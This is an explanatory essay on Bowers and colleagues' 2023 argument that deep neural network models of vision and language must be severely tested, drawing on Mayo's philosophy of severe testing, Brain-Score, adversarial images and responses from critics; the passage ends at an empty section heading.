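# Bowers and colleagues on severely testing deep learning models of cognition

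## The article and Mayo's idea of severe testing

In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers who compare deep neural networks (DNNs) with human minds rarely test their claims that the two are alike in ways that could show those claims to be false. DNNs are the many-layered computer models behind image recognition and chatbots. By the time the article appeared, some researchers were also presenting them as the best available models of how people see.

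Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wrote the article with Gaurav Malhotra, Federico Adolfi, Marin Dujmović, Milton Montero, Valerio Biscione, Guillermo Puebla, John Hummel and Rachel Heaton. *Cognitive Systems Research* published it in December 2023 as article 101158 of volume 82. According to the abstract, they first explain what severe testing is and why it matters for opaque models. They then give examples of researchers who made strong claims of similarity between deep neural networks and humans without severely testing them. Finally, they ask why the field undervalues severe testing, and partly blame peer review.

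The idea of a severe test comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who discussed the article in January 2026 in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on her blog, Error Statistics. The account below of the article's content is based on its abstract, Mayo's quotations from it and Bowers and colleagues' descriptions of it in other papers. The two most important of those papers are *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), in which Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues made a long case about vision in particular, and *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their reply to other researchers' commentaries on it. The reply refers readers to the 2023 article for the detailed argument about severe tests.

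### DNNs as models of vision and language

A DNN takes in something like the pixel values of a photograph and passes them through layers of simple units to an output, such as the label "cat". *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* defines "deep" as referring to the multiple layers between input and output. Each connection between units has a number, called a parameter, and training on examples adjusts these parameters until the outputs are mostly right. In ordinary training, nobody specifies which features of the image the network should use.

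Deep neural networks (DNNs) could identify objects in photographs, unlike the models of vision that psychologists had built. In ImageNet, an annual contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. In 2017, its last year, 29 of the 38 competing teams scored above 95 percent, which matched or beat people on the same images. According to *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, that success and an analogy between DNNs and the visual cortex of primates set off the debate over DNNs as models of the brain.

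A machine can do a task well in a different way from people, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that it resembles them. But DNNs were also better than rival models at predicting which images people misclassify, and at predicting brain activity, both in single cells of monkeys and in human brain scans. Bowers and colleagues collected the claims that followed, such as Mehrer and colleagues' 2021 statement that DNNs were the current best models of visual processing in the primate brain.

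Something similar happened with language. Language models learn to write grammatical sentences by predicting the next word of a text, although nobody has built a grammar into them. Some researchers concluded that children may not need an innate grammar either. Schrimpf and colleagues also reported in 2021 that one family of language models could predict nearly all the explainable variation in brain responses to written sentences. They suggested that an adequate model of language processing in the brain might be closer than people had thought, but Bowers and colleagues dispute this.

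### Benchmark studies and controlled experiments

Most of this evidence comes from benchmark studies, which score a model by how well it predicts human behaviour or brain activity over a set of images or sentences, without manipulating anything to test a hypothesis. The best-known case in vision is Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) describes it as ranking models of object recognition by how well they predict a wide range of neural and behavioural data. Brain-Score's makers described a more ambitious aim, writing that it scores a network "on how similar it is to the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition". The dispute is about whether predicting the data well shows that a model's mechanisms are similar to the brain's.

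A controlled experiment deliberately changes one factor to test a hypothesis and rule out other explanations. To find out whether people recognise objects by shape, a psychologist might show them photographs and line drawings of the same objects under the same viewing conditions. The drawings keep the shape but remove most of the colour and texture. If people recognise the drawings about as well as the photographs, they probably rely mostly on shape.

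The same data can serve either purpose. One of the studies behind Brain-Score recorded from neurons in two macaques while the experimenters varied the size, position and orientation of objects. Another compared photographs with line drawings, among many other manipulations. As Brain-Score stood in 2022, it averaged over all these conditions and gave each model one overall number per study, so the effect of any single manipulation disappeared from the result. (Brain-Score has since taken in several datasets from psychological experiments, as Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *MindSet*, acknowledge in a revised version of their paper.)

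The averaging matters because of confounds, which are features that vary together with the one of interest, so that either could explain a result. Photographs contain many confounds. For example, things shaped like cats usually have fur, so a high score on photographs of cats could come from the outline or from the fur.

### Mayo's two requirements

Mayo set out her account of evidence in her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*. She takes the word "severity" from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its conjectures, but she complains that he never adequately defined it. Her definition has a weak and a strong form.

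Under the weak requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement and had little or no capacity to find a flaw in the claim even if there was one. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test" in the book's opening pages, which she posted as Error Statistics' *How My Book Begins* (2019). Her favourite illustration is a Texan who fires haphazardly at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the clusters of holes. He looks like a marksman, but the procedure didn't test his aim, because it would have produced bull's-eyes for anyone who could fire a gun.

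Under the strong requirement, agreement counts as evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it and found few or none. Mayo's example in Error Statistics' *Severity* (2019) uses bathroom scales. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip, and all three show a gain of at least four pounds. All three also register the right difference when she picks up three one-pound books, and none shows any change in the books' weight after the trip. Any one scale might be off, but it would be a preposterous coincidence for all three to be right about the books and wrong about her in the same direction, so she concludes that she has gained weight.

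As Mayo says, a reader can accept the weak requirement and stay undecided about the strong one. This matters for the argument about DNNs because Bowers and colleagues' main complaint depends only on the weak one. By Mayo's account, they hold that many celebrated demonstrations of likeness fail even that minimal standard. In their view, showing that one model predicts the data better than another is not enough to meet it.

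A severe test must also be unlikely to fault a claim that is sound. *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics* (Mayo, 2024) gives a short definition of a severe test as one that would probably have found the claim flawed, "just if it is". Bowers has used a similar formula since at least 2022, when the workshop talk *Researchers Comparing DNNs to Brains Need to Adopt Standard Methods of Science* described a severe test as having a high probability of falsifying a model "if and only if" it is false in some relevant way. So a test that every model would fail, good or bad, is no more severe than one that every model would pass.

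### Severity in numbers

In formal statistics, the strong requirement becomes a probability one can compute. Mayo's running example, in Error Statistics' *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018), is a water plant whose discharge should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers take 100 readings, each with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and observe a mean of 152. The standard error, which measures how far a sample mean typically differs from the true mean, is 10/√100 = 1 degree.

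If we subtract 150 from every measurement, the true mean is an unknown μ, the standard error is 1 and the observed mean is 2. How severely have these data tested the claim that μ is above some value c?

Mayo asks that the data accord with the claim, and that there be a high probability of a worse fit if the claim is false. For "μ is above c", a worse fit means a sample mean lower than 2. The claim is false whenever μ equals c or lies below it. Among those cases a sample mean below 2 is least probable when μ is exactly c, so the boundary is the hardest case, and Mayo computes the severity there:

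severity of "μ > c" = Pr(sample mean ≤ 2, if μ = c) = Φ((2 − c)/1)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out at z or lower.

| Claim | Calculation | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| μ is above 0 | Φ(2) | 0.98 |
| μ is above 0.5 | Φ(1.5) | 0.93 |
| μ is above 1 | Φ(1) | 0.84 |
| μ is above 2 | Φ(0) | 0.50 |
| μ is above 3 | Φ(−1) | 0.16 |

Mayo's teaching slides, Error Statistics (2019), give the same values for "above 150", "above 151" and so on, except that she truncates the first, 0.977, to 0.97 instead of rounding it to 0.98.

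With an ordinary significance test, we would stop at the top row and conclude that μ is above 0. The rows below show how quickly the support weakens as the claimed lower bound rises. If μ were exactly 2, half of all samples would have a mean below 2, so the observed mean is, in Mayo's words, "terrible evidence" that μ is above 2. The same data can test one claim well and a bolder one badly, so severity depends on both the claim and the test and can't be assigned to a dataset alone.

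For Mayo, severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. A commenter on her blog pointed out that in this simple case the number equals a Bayesian probability, the degree of belief one would reach after starting with no preference among values of μ. Mayo replied that agreeing on the numbers does not settle the disagreement about what they mean.

The part of the calculation most relevant to DNNs concerns null results. Suppose the observed mean is 1, too low for the usual test to conclude that μ is above 0. The inference that μ is 0 or less has a severity of only 0.16, because if μ were 0, the sample mean would be higher than 1 only 16 percent of the time. The looser claim that μ is 2 or less has a severity of 0.84. The claim that a DNN sees as humans do likewise says that some difference is absent, so failing to find that difference supports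 the claim only to the extent that the study could have found it.

### Shape, texture and the ten images that matter

Suppose, for example, that people classify 100 images by shape and a model classifies the same images by texture. Shape and texture indicate the same label for 90 of the images, but in the other 10 the outline belongs to one category and the surface to another. The model then agrees with people on 90 percent of the images, even though it never uses shape.

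If the claim that the model classifies by shape is false in the way described, the 90 agreements still happen, so they don't test the claim, just as the bull's-eyes on the barn don't test the shooter's aim. Only the 10 conflicting images can test it, and the model disagrees with people on all of them.

A second invented model uses shape but misreads one image in ten at random. It will also agree with people on about 90 images, so the overall score does not distinguish the two models. On the images where the cues conflict, it should agree with people about 9 times out of 10, against 0 for the texture model. If the researcher had collected only images on which the cues agree, the texture model would have scored 100 percent and the shape model about 90, and the wrong model would have ranked first.

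The confound between shape and texture is real. Biscione and colleagues use it to explain how a DNN that relies on texture could still predict activity in a brain that relies on shape, and experimenters have separated the two cues with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A model that gets all 10 conflicting images right isn't relying on texture, but it might rely on some other cue that varies with shape in those pictures.

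### Why opaque models need severe tests most

According to the abstract, the reason is that these models are opaque, have many free parameters, and may solve a given task in several different ways.

A free parameter is a number that training adjusts to fit the data. A model with millions of them can fit the same labels in many ways, and training can settle on any that works, including some that no person would use. For example, networks learned to classify photographs by a single, nearly invisible pixel that experimenters had planted in them. So, in Mayo's terms, the probability that a model agrees with humans can be high even if the claim that it is like them is false.

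With a transparent model, a researcher could find the mechanism by inspecting the model. Hummel, one of the nine authors, helped build an earlier network called JIM, which recognises simple line drawings from their parts and the relations between the parts. Its designers built in that scheme, so nobody has to infer it from the network's scores. The parameters of a trained DNN are hard, perhaps impossible, to read in this way, so the researcher has to work out the mechanism from behaviour, and how much they learn depends almost entirely on the choice of test.

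None of this applies to the engineer's question of whether the model labels pictures correctly. Accuracy on a fair sample of new pictures is a good test of that. Mayo makes the same distinction, saying that the problem starts when people infer from good performance that DNNs mimic human cognition.

### What severity demands in practice

In a passage that Mayo quotes, Bowers and colleagues admit that they have not settled what severity requirements mean in practice, granting that "many questions arise". They add that current testing "does not even come close to any reasonable severity requirement". The second remark is meant to soften the first, and it partly succeeds, because we can see that a test is too weak without knowing exactly how severe it should be.

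In the water example, severity can be calculated because the statistician knows how sample means would vary if the claim were false. There is no such distribution for the claim "this network recognises objects the way people do". That claim could be false because the network uses texture, backgrounds, planted pixels or something nobody has thought of, and no one can say how probable a given score would be across all of these. Mayo holds that severity also applies to informal tests, without a number, but in her 2024 slides she still asks how far machine learning and black-box models can have error control "at least qualitatively".

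The phrase "false in some relevant manner" also doesn't specify what counts as relevant. Every model differs from a brain in some respect, so a researcher has to say which similarity they are claiming before anyone can design a test that would reveal its absence. The claim that a network relies on shape is specific enough to test this way, but a researcher who makes the much vaguer claim that DNNs are the best current models of human vision can always answer a failed test by saying that the difference it found was not relevant.

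## The authors' case: good predictions do not show a shared mechanism

A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in entirely different ways. Bowers and colleagues take this example from Guest and Martin (2021). The clocks agree because both track the time of day. Similarly, when a DNN and a brain receive the same photographs, the activity in both depends on those photographs, so we should expect some agreement between them even if their mechanisms differ.

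Confounds can also produce high scores. When shape and texture are correlated across images, a model that uses one can predict a brain that uses the other. More images of the same kind won't expose the difference, so researchers have to vary the features independently. Two systems that represent objects alike will also predict each other well, so Bowers and colleagues don't dismiss high scores as meaningless. They argue that a high score can occur whether the two systems represent objects alike or rely on different, correlated features.

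In 2022, Dujmović and others tested whether a network that obviously cheats would still resemble a brain on the usual measures. Their test addresses the possible reply that a network that resembles a brain probably works like one. They used representational similarity analysis, in which researchers show the same images to a network and a brain, measure how much each system's responses to every pair of images differ, and correlate the two sets of differences.

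They trained a network on photographs that macaques had viewed, after adding to each a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the category. The network learned to rely on the patch. When the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), an area that supports object recognition, this network scored about as high as networks trained on ordinary photographs. Other placements lowered its score. The position of the patches did not affect the score of a network trained without them.

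The experimenters had to arrange the patches deliberately to suit the monkey data. So the result shows that a high score can come from a completely different strategy, but not how often this happens with real benchmarks.

### Backgrounds in Brain-Score

Brain-Score mostly uses a different calculation, described in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019). Monkeys looked at 2,560 images for a tenth of a second each, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, and 168 in IT. Each image contained one object pasted onto a random natural background. For each site, the researchers used some of the images to find the weighted combination of the model's units that best matched the recordings. They used that combination to predict the site's responses to the remaining images. The model's score for an area is the median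 correlation between predicted and actual responses.

Random backgrounds are a sensible precaution because they can't reveal which object is in the picture. But neurons may respond to the background too, and the fitting procedure will use any model unit that helps predict their responses, including units that respond to grass or sky. According to Biscione and colleagues, a 2024 conference poster by Malhotra and Bowers showed that the backgrounds, rather than the objects, largely drive Brain-Score's predictions for V4 and IT.

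A poster is weaker evidence than a full paper, but this finding concerns the benchmark's own images, with no planted pixels. If it holds up, the score that the benchmark's makers offered as a measure of object recognition mostly measures something else.

Other results also suggest that the scores don't separate mechanisms well. Bowers and colleagues cite work in which even untrained networks, which can't identify anything, predicted brain data relatively well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which very different architectures reached similar scores, and the variety of the training images mattered more consistently than the architecture. The scores also depend heavily on the dataset. In 2022 one small network scored .783 on one Brain-Score dataset for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and .245 on another.

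Behavioural scores have a similar weakness. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured how often people and networks made mistakes on the same images, and found very little overlap beyond what chance would produce, even for CORnet-S, a network with one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. Networks trained on far more images later matched people's mistakes more closely. But on pictures reduced to their edges, the agreement for Brain-Score's ten leading models was still only .17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

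### Predicting brain responses to language

Bowers and colleagues make the same complaint about language models. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the brain scans of people listening to 70 minutes of short stories. Bowers and colleagues report that the correlation between predicted and actual signals approached .02, which they convert to about .004 of the variance. That conversion looks wrong. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of .02 gives .0004, and a share of .004 would need a correlation of about .06. Either way, the model accounted for less than one percent of the variance in the signal.

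The quality of these predictions also correlated with how well listeners understood each story, and this correlation was much stronger, at .50. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that language models help clarify how the brain computes meaning. But they hadn't manipulated the stories to test any hypothesis, so the correlation could have come from something as simple as how common the words were.

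Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that a language model could predict nearly 100 percent of the explainable variance in responses to written sentences. In their reply to commentators, Bowers and colleagues point to an appendix of that paper, which shows that the explainable variance was only 4 to 10 percent of the total in three of the four datasets. For those three, the model therefore predicted at most roughly 4 to 10 percent of the total variance.

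Dividing by explainable variance has a good standard defence. Brain recordings are noisy, and much of the signal has nothing to do with the sentence on the screen, so researchers estimate a ceiling, for example from how well people's responses predict one another's, and judge the model against that. If the ceiling is 7 percent and the model explains 7 percent, counting the other 93 percent against the model would penalise it for noise in the recordings. A small raw percentage is therefore not in itself evidence against the model.

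The defence doesn't touch the problem of confounds, though. If common words and rare words produce different brain responses, that difference is part of the explainable variance too, and a model could score well by tracking it. Another detail from the appendices is more awkward for Schrimpf and colleagues. Their models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, and in some analyses the predictions there were numerically better. If the match came from a shared way of processing language, we would expect the opposite. (Bowers and colleagues go on to suggest that the match may resemble a spurious correlation between mouse brains and cryptocurrency prices. That seems too harsh, since the model and the people had at least read the same sentences.)

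In a more pointed test, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained networks on artificial languages with sentence structures that no natural language has and that people struggle to process. The networks learned to match verbs to singular and plural nouns in these languages too. Such a network looks human in this respect when tested only on ordinary text, and researchers have to give it an unnatural language to see how it differs from people.

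### Rearranging the parts of an object

On Error Statistics, Mayo picks out an experiment on how people and DNNs perceive the relations between an object's parts. Both learn to sort objects from labelled examples, without being told that the category depends on how the parts are arranged. When the same parts are then rearranged so that what was above is now below, people change their answer but the DNNs don't.

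Mayo's short summary leaves out a control that makes this a much better test. Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996) taught people to recognise simple line figures and then altered the figures in two ways. In one version, they moved only one line, from above its neighbour to below it or the reverse. In the other, they moved two lines, which changed more of the picture but kept every such relation intact. Across five experiments, people often mistook the second version for the original but rarely mistook the first. They can't have been reacting simply to the amount of change, because they missed the bigger change more often. DNNs trained on the same figures mistook both versions for the original.

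In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) examined the internal representations of convolutional networks, then the standard image networks, after training them on large sets of objects. When they carefully controlled the alterations, the number of changed relations best predicted what people did, but the networks were equally sensitive to every kind of change.

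Malhotra and colleagues altered the training set until relations were the only reliable cue to the category. This addressed a possible defence of the networks, that they had never needed relations to tell objects apart. The change didn't make the networks more sensitive to relations in general.

This test comes close to what Mayo asks for. The claim is specific, a network that tracked relations would have passed, and the researchers tested the most obvious excuse for failure. But the result covers only one type of network and some rather artificial shapes. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people use the image on the retina to infer an object in the world, and read a changed relation as a change to that object. The experiments fit this explanation, but they are stronger evidence that people and the networks differ than for any particular account of why.

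### Do people read fooling images as networks do?

Some evidence against DNNs as models of vision comes from adversarial images, which are designed to make a network err. One kind, the fooling image, looks like static or an abstract pattern to people, but a network classifies it as a robin or an electric guitar with over 99 percent confidence. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone challenged the idea that people can't make sense of such images. They showed people the images with lists of labels and reported that close to 90 percent of participants picked the network's label more often than chance.

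Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* In the most striking experiment, each participant saw 48 images and chose among 48 labels for each. Random guessing would match the network's labels once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, 88 percent of participants agreed in one version of the experiment and 90 percent in the other, but about 45 percent would count as agreeing if everyone guessed at random.

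The average participant matched the network on about 10 percent of the images, or roughly five out of 48. Of the 335 people in the two versions, not one matched it on half the images or more. Ten percent is still almost five times the chance rate of 2 percent, so there was something to explain. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, and they ran five new experiments:

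- They changed the wrong answers. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. With three random labels as alternatives, people agreed with the network on 49.8 percent of such images. When the alternatives also fitted the image (lighter, missile and table lamp for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5 percent, where chance was 25.
- They swapped the images. For each category they used the fooling image that other people had judged most like it, or the one judged least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both.
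- They compared four types of fooling image. With ten labels to choose from, agreement was about 26 percent for images aimed at networks trained on photographs and close to the chance level of 10 percent for images aimed at networks trained on handwritten digits.
- They made their own static-like images to fool two networks trained on photographs, AlexNet and ResNet-18. People performed at chance, and no single image did significantly better.
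- They chose images that fooled at least nine of ten different networks. With tempting alternatives, people again agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance, while any two networks agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time.

The second experiment is weaker than it looks, because it used the images that people find least like a penguin, so it's no surprise that people didn't call them penguins. But the network treated both sets alike, which is the more telling result. The researchers also chose the tempting labels by eye, which gave them some freedom to lower agreement. Still, the network had all of those labels available, among a thousand, and didn't choose them. The last experiment addresses a fairer concern, that fooling images might depend on quirks of individual networks, in which case the results wouldn't apply to networks in general.

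People aren't completely immune to adversarial images. Dujmović and colleagues cite a study in which researchers altered photographs to mislead networks, then showed people the results for about 70 milliseconds. Human accuracy dropped by less than 10 percent, while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence. All these experiments used networks that are now old, so they don't show how current models respond to fooling images.

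### MindSet: Vision

Biscione and colleagues built a toolbox, MindSet: Vision, so that other researchers could run this kind of test without searching the psychology literature. It contains 30 sets of images, each based on a well-established finding about human vision and including a deliberate manipulation. They tested 15 DNNs on nine of the sets. Almost all of the networks scored high on Brain-Score, and two were its top-ranked models at the time.

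| Test | What people do | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|
| Amodal completion | See a partly covered shape as whole | Much the same |
| Non-accidental properties | Notice changes in features that stay the same from most viewpoints, such as straightness, more than changes in degree of curvature | Much the same |
| Jastrow illusion | See the lower of two identical arcs as longer | Most did too, some with estimates ten times the real size |
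| Ebbinghaus illusion | See a circle as larger when small circles surround it | Mixed results |
| Müller-Lyer illusion | See a line as longer when the fins at its ends point outward | Mostly no illusion |
| Relations between parts | Notice a changed relation more than a shift in position | No such sensitivity |
| Three sets of altered object pictures | Recognise over 90 percent | Fell well short |

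For the illusions, Biscione and colleagues trained a small network to estimate size from the DNN's internal activity, using pictures that produce no illusion, and then tested it on pictures that do. If the DNN represents a line as people see it, the small network should overestimate the line's length when the fins point outward.

More than one laboratory has reported such successes. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained only on photographs become sensitive to non-accidental properties. Bowers and colleagues say this surprised them, and they then replicated it. They also accept a 2021 finding that some networks make human-like mistakes about how glossy a surface is, provided they learn without labels.

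We should be a little careful with the table, because for the illusions and the similarity tests it reports only the layer of each network with the largest effect. Brain-Score also picks a model's best layer, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But results varied a lot from layer to layer, and some that looked human-like did not hold up under closer analysis. Biscione and colleagues acknowledge that these nine experiments aren't a strong test of the networks as models of vision, and they have "no doubt" that someone can build DNNs that pass many of them.

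### What newer models do

The 15 networks belong to families of image models from 2022 or earlier. People now mostly encounter machine vision through vision-language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which accept both pictures and text. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gene Tangtartharakul, Katherine Storrs and their colleagues gave commercial models of this kind tests that a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the models recognised a banana from its outline and a bear from its silhouette. So the old finding that networks rely on texture, and struggle when only shape remains, no longer describes the best systems well.

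The same models did badly on tasks that seem much easier, such as comparing the lengths of two lines, matching unfamiliar blobs or telling overlapping shapes apart. On more than a dozen of the simple and intermediate tests, their scores would count as a clinical deficit in a person. Storrs says a few patients have shown a similar pattern, but it is incredibly rare. She suspects the cause is the training data, which include plenty of named objects but few captions that give a line's exact length or position.

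Other tests give similar results. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could compare two images, move from one clue to the next or follow a continuous line. The models barely beat guessing on two variants that people find trivial. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a test on which Gemini 3 Pro scored about 45 percent and GPT-5.2 about 20 percent. Three-year-olds scored about 40 percent and six-year-olds about 65 percent. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may be out of date.

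These tests measure ability, so failing them is stronger evidence about mechanism than passing them. When a model fails at something every child can do, its vision probably works differently from the child's, although the failure may also come from misinterpreting the task. If a later model passes, that won't show that its vision works like a child's, for the same reason that good object recognition didn't.

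Some recent studies look at how models behave as well as whether they succeed. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave models classic visual search tasks and used the length of their written reasoning as a stand-in for human reaction time. The models matched humans in some ways and differed in others, and Wick argues that the differences are as informative as the matches.

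DNNs have also improved at perceiving three-dimensional shape, which earlier ones handled poorly. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* reports that models trained on sequences of views, along with information about how the viewer was moving, matched 350 people at judging shapes and predicted people's errors and reaction times. This impressive result supports the idea that more human-like training helps. But predicting errors and reaction times is still prediction, and Bowers and colleagues would presumably want to know which features of the images produced the match.

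*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes the kind of controlled comparison Bowers and colleagues have in mind. People recognised 92 percent of shapes with three-dimensional cues and 87 percent of flat ones. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, scored 95 and 84 percent, and like people it relied on the cues differently for familiar and unusual viewpoints. For this result, the researchers had retrained only its final layer, using only familiar viewpoints. When they retrained all the layers, networks could recognise the shapes from unusual viewpoints by the outer contour alone, which people could not do.

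## The case for benchmarks and general models

Most of the published opposition to Bowers and colleagues is directed at the companion article, *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, rather than the article on severe testing. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints long articles together with commentaries by other researchers and a reply from the authors. The commentaries on *Deep Problems* came out in December 2023, the same month as the article on severe testing, so the commentators were not responding to its argument about severity.

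Several commentators took the article as a call to give up on DNNs. Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, wrote that it "advocates for jettisoning" them in favour of toy models. Bowers and colleagues flatly deny this. The first of the four approaches they had recommended was to keep working with standard DNNs but change their design and training to fit the results of psychological experiments. They object to the claims researchers make about current networks and to the dismissal of other kinds of model. By their own count, though, seven commentaries made the same mistake, which suggests that the article's tone was more pessimistic than its recommendations.

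### What a failed test counts against

Golan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that DNNs are a language for stating theories. In principle, a large enough network can imitate any dynamical system, so it can implement any mechanism a psychologist might propose. A failed test therefore refutes only the network tested. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they judge a research programme by whether its failures lead to better theories, and they think the DNN programme does well by this standard. For example, after researchers found that networks rely on texture, they devised training methods that made them rely more on larger structures in the image.

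Bowers and colleagues reply that nobody claimed one network's failure refutes all networks. They also point out that researchers discovered networks' reliance on texture and vulnerability to adversarial images through controlled experiments with unnatural pictures. They say Golan and colleagues name no insight that came from a benchmark study.

If DNNs are a language that can express any mechanism, then calling them the best models of human vision is saying very little about vision. It's a bit like calling English the best theory of gravity because physicists can state good theories in it. The claim is informative only when it is about particular networks trained in a particular way, and those are the networks that failed the tests. Golan and colleagues defend such networks on empirical grounds, arguing that no other models recognise objects about as well as people do, and that none predict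 people's errors on particular images better. The strength of that argument depends on what good predictions show.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, ask for patience. Wichmann and Geirhos had earlier helped to show how little networks' mistakes overlapped with people's, but they now describe any such difference as a snapshot in time. Networks used to fail on distorted images, and some now match or beat people on them. Newer networks make somewhat more human-like errors, and some rely on shape about as much as people do. The three researchers are not surprised that a network trained to label still photographs fails at other tasks, since nobody expects a model of motion perception to predict how light a surface looks. They add that for many of those tasks, no traditional model succeeds either.

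The vision-language models of 2026, which recognise a banana from its outline, partly support the defenders of general models, but a later network's success doesn't show that a claim about an earlier one was true. Bowers and colleagues call the belief that image-computable DNNs are the most promising models a "faith-based prophecy". That seems unfair given the fixes Wichmann and colleagues list, but at least one of them, the shift from texture to shape, came after a controlled experiment had exposed the weakness.

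Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that DNNs often match human accuracy with strategies unlike ours, and they report that the problem is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. They propose better training data and learning algorithms to fix it. Bowers and colleagues welcome this and are trying similar changes themselves.

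Language research has a parallel. *Surprisal* measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it, and people tend to read surprising words more slowly. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), surprisal computed from larger language models fits people's reading times worse. Scale could have both effects, because a larger network may learn to use shape and also pick up regularities that people never notice.

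### Must a model of vision accept photographs?

Many of the commentators require a model to be image-computable, meaning that it can take any image as input. Love and Mok argue that the most basic test of a model is whether it can perform its intended task. Golan and colleagues argue that image-computable models are easier to refute, because they make a prediction about every image and experimenters can search for the images where they fail. They cite the work on adversarial images by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers as an example of the severe tests this allows. Nobody could have run those experiments on JIM, the hand-built network that accepts only simple line drawings.

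Bowers and colleagues answer that recognising photographs is "a perk, not a barrier to entry", and that models should be valued for explaining findings. JIM explains why people notice changed relations between parts. Stephen Grossberg's networks reproduce a range of illusions from simple inputs. Another group's networks explain some forms of crowding, which is difficulty identifying something that has close neighbours. Current DNNs do not explain these forms. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who helped create AlexNet, began designing networks that represent wholes and their parts because he thought people see that way. Many of these models would do badly on Brain-Score, and some could not be tested on it.

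The commentators' practical argument is still a good reason to test image-computable models severely, though it gives no reason to expect that they will pass.

### Images designed to make models disagree

Three years earlier, *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) had proposed one way to test models severely from the benchmark side. It began with much the same worry as Bowers and colleagues. For example, if owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, a network could separate pets from wild animals by traces of the camera. It might then score higher than a network that relied on the animals' appearance.

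Their solution was to build images on which two models disagree. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until, say, model A detects a 7 and not a 3, while model B detects a 3 and not a 7. If A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7, and so on, the program tries to raise this score:

score = the smallest of A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3) and 1 − B(7)

Suppose model A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while model B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, so the score is the lowest of them, 0.8. If B also gave 0.9 to a 7, the last number and the score would both fall to 0.1. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75. People can't agree with both models about such an image, so their answers must count against at least one.

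In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images, 20 for every pair among nine models of digit recognition, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The model that best predicted their judgments overall was a generative one, which learns what each digit looks like and estimates how likely each digit is to have produced the image. Most of the others were discriminative models, which learn only to attach labels to images. On the ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models predicted people's judgments better than that generative model did. In a second experiment, with seven models and small photographs, the best model overall was again not the best on the ordinary images.

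So the choice of images changed the ranking, and Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte concluded that natural images "do not provide a severe test" even of 2020 models. Two of the three later signed the commentary against Bowers and colleagues.

Their experiments also suggest how to judge severity when nobody can calculate it. They wrote that they would ideally have chosen each image by how much people's answers should reduce the uncertainty about which model is right. Calculating this for complex networks was too difficult without strong assumptions, so they used the disagreement score as a stand-in. The score requires only two rival models that make different predictions, not a probability for every way in which a network might be unlike a person.

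This method is weak because it compares models with one another. The winner may simply be less wrong than the rest, and Mayo's standard requires more. But the researchers also measured how well the average answer of the other participants predicted each person's answers. In both experiments, that average predicted people's answers better than any model did. No model passed this test, but something that sees like a human could, so the test meets the second half of the severity standard.

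### Shared benchmarks and isolated effects

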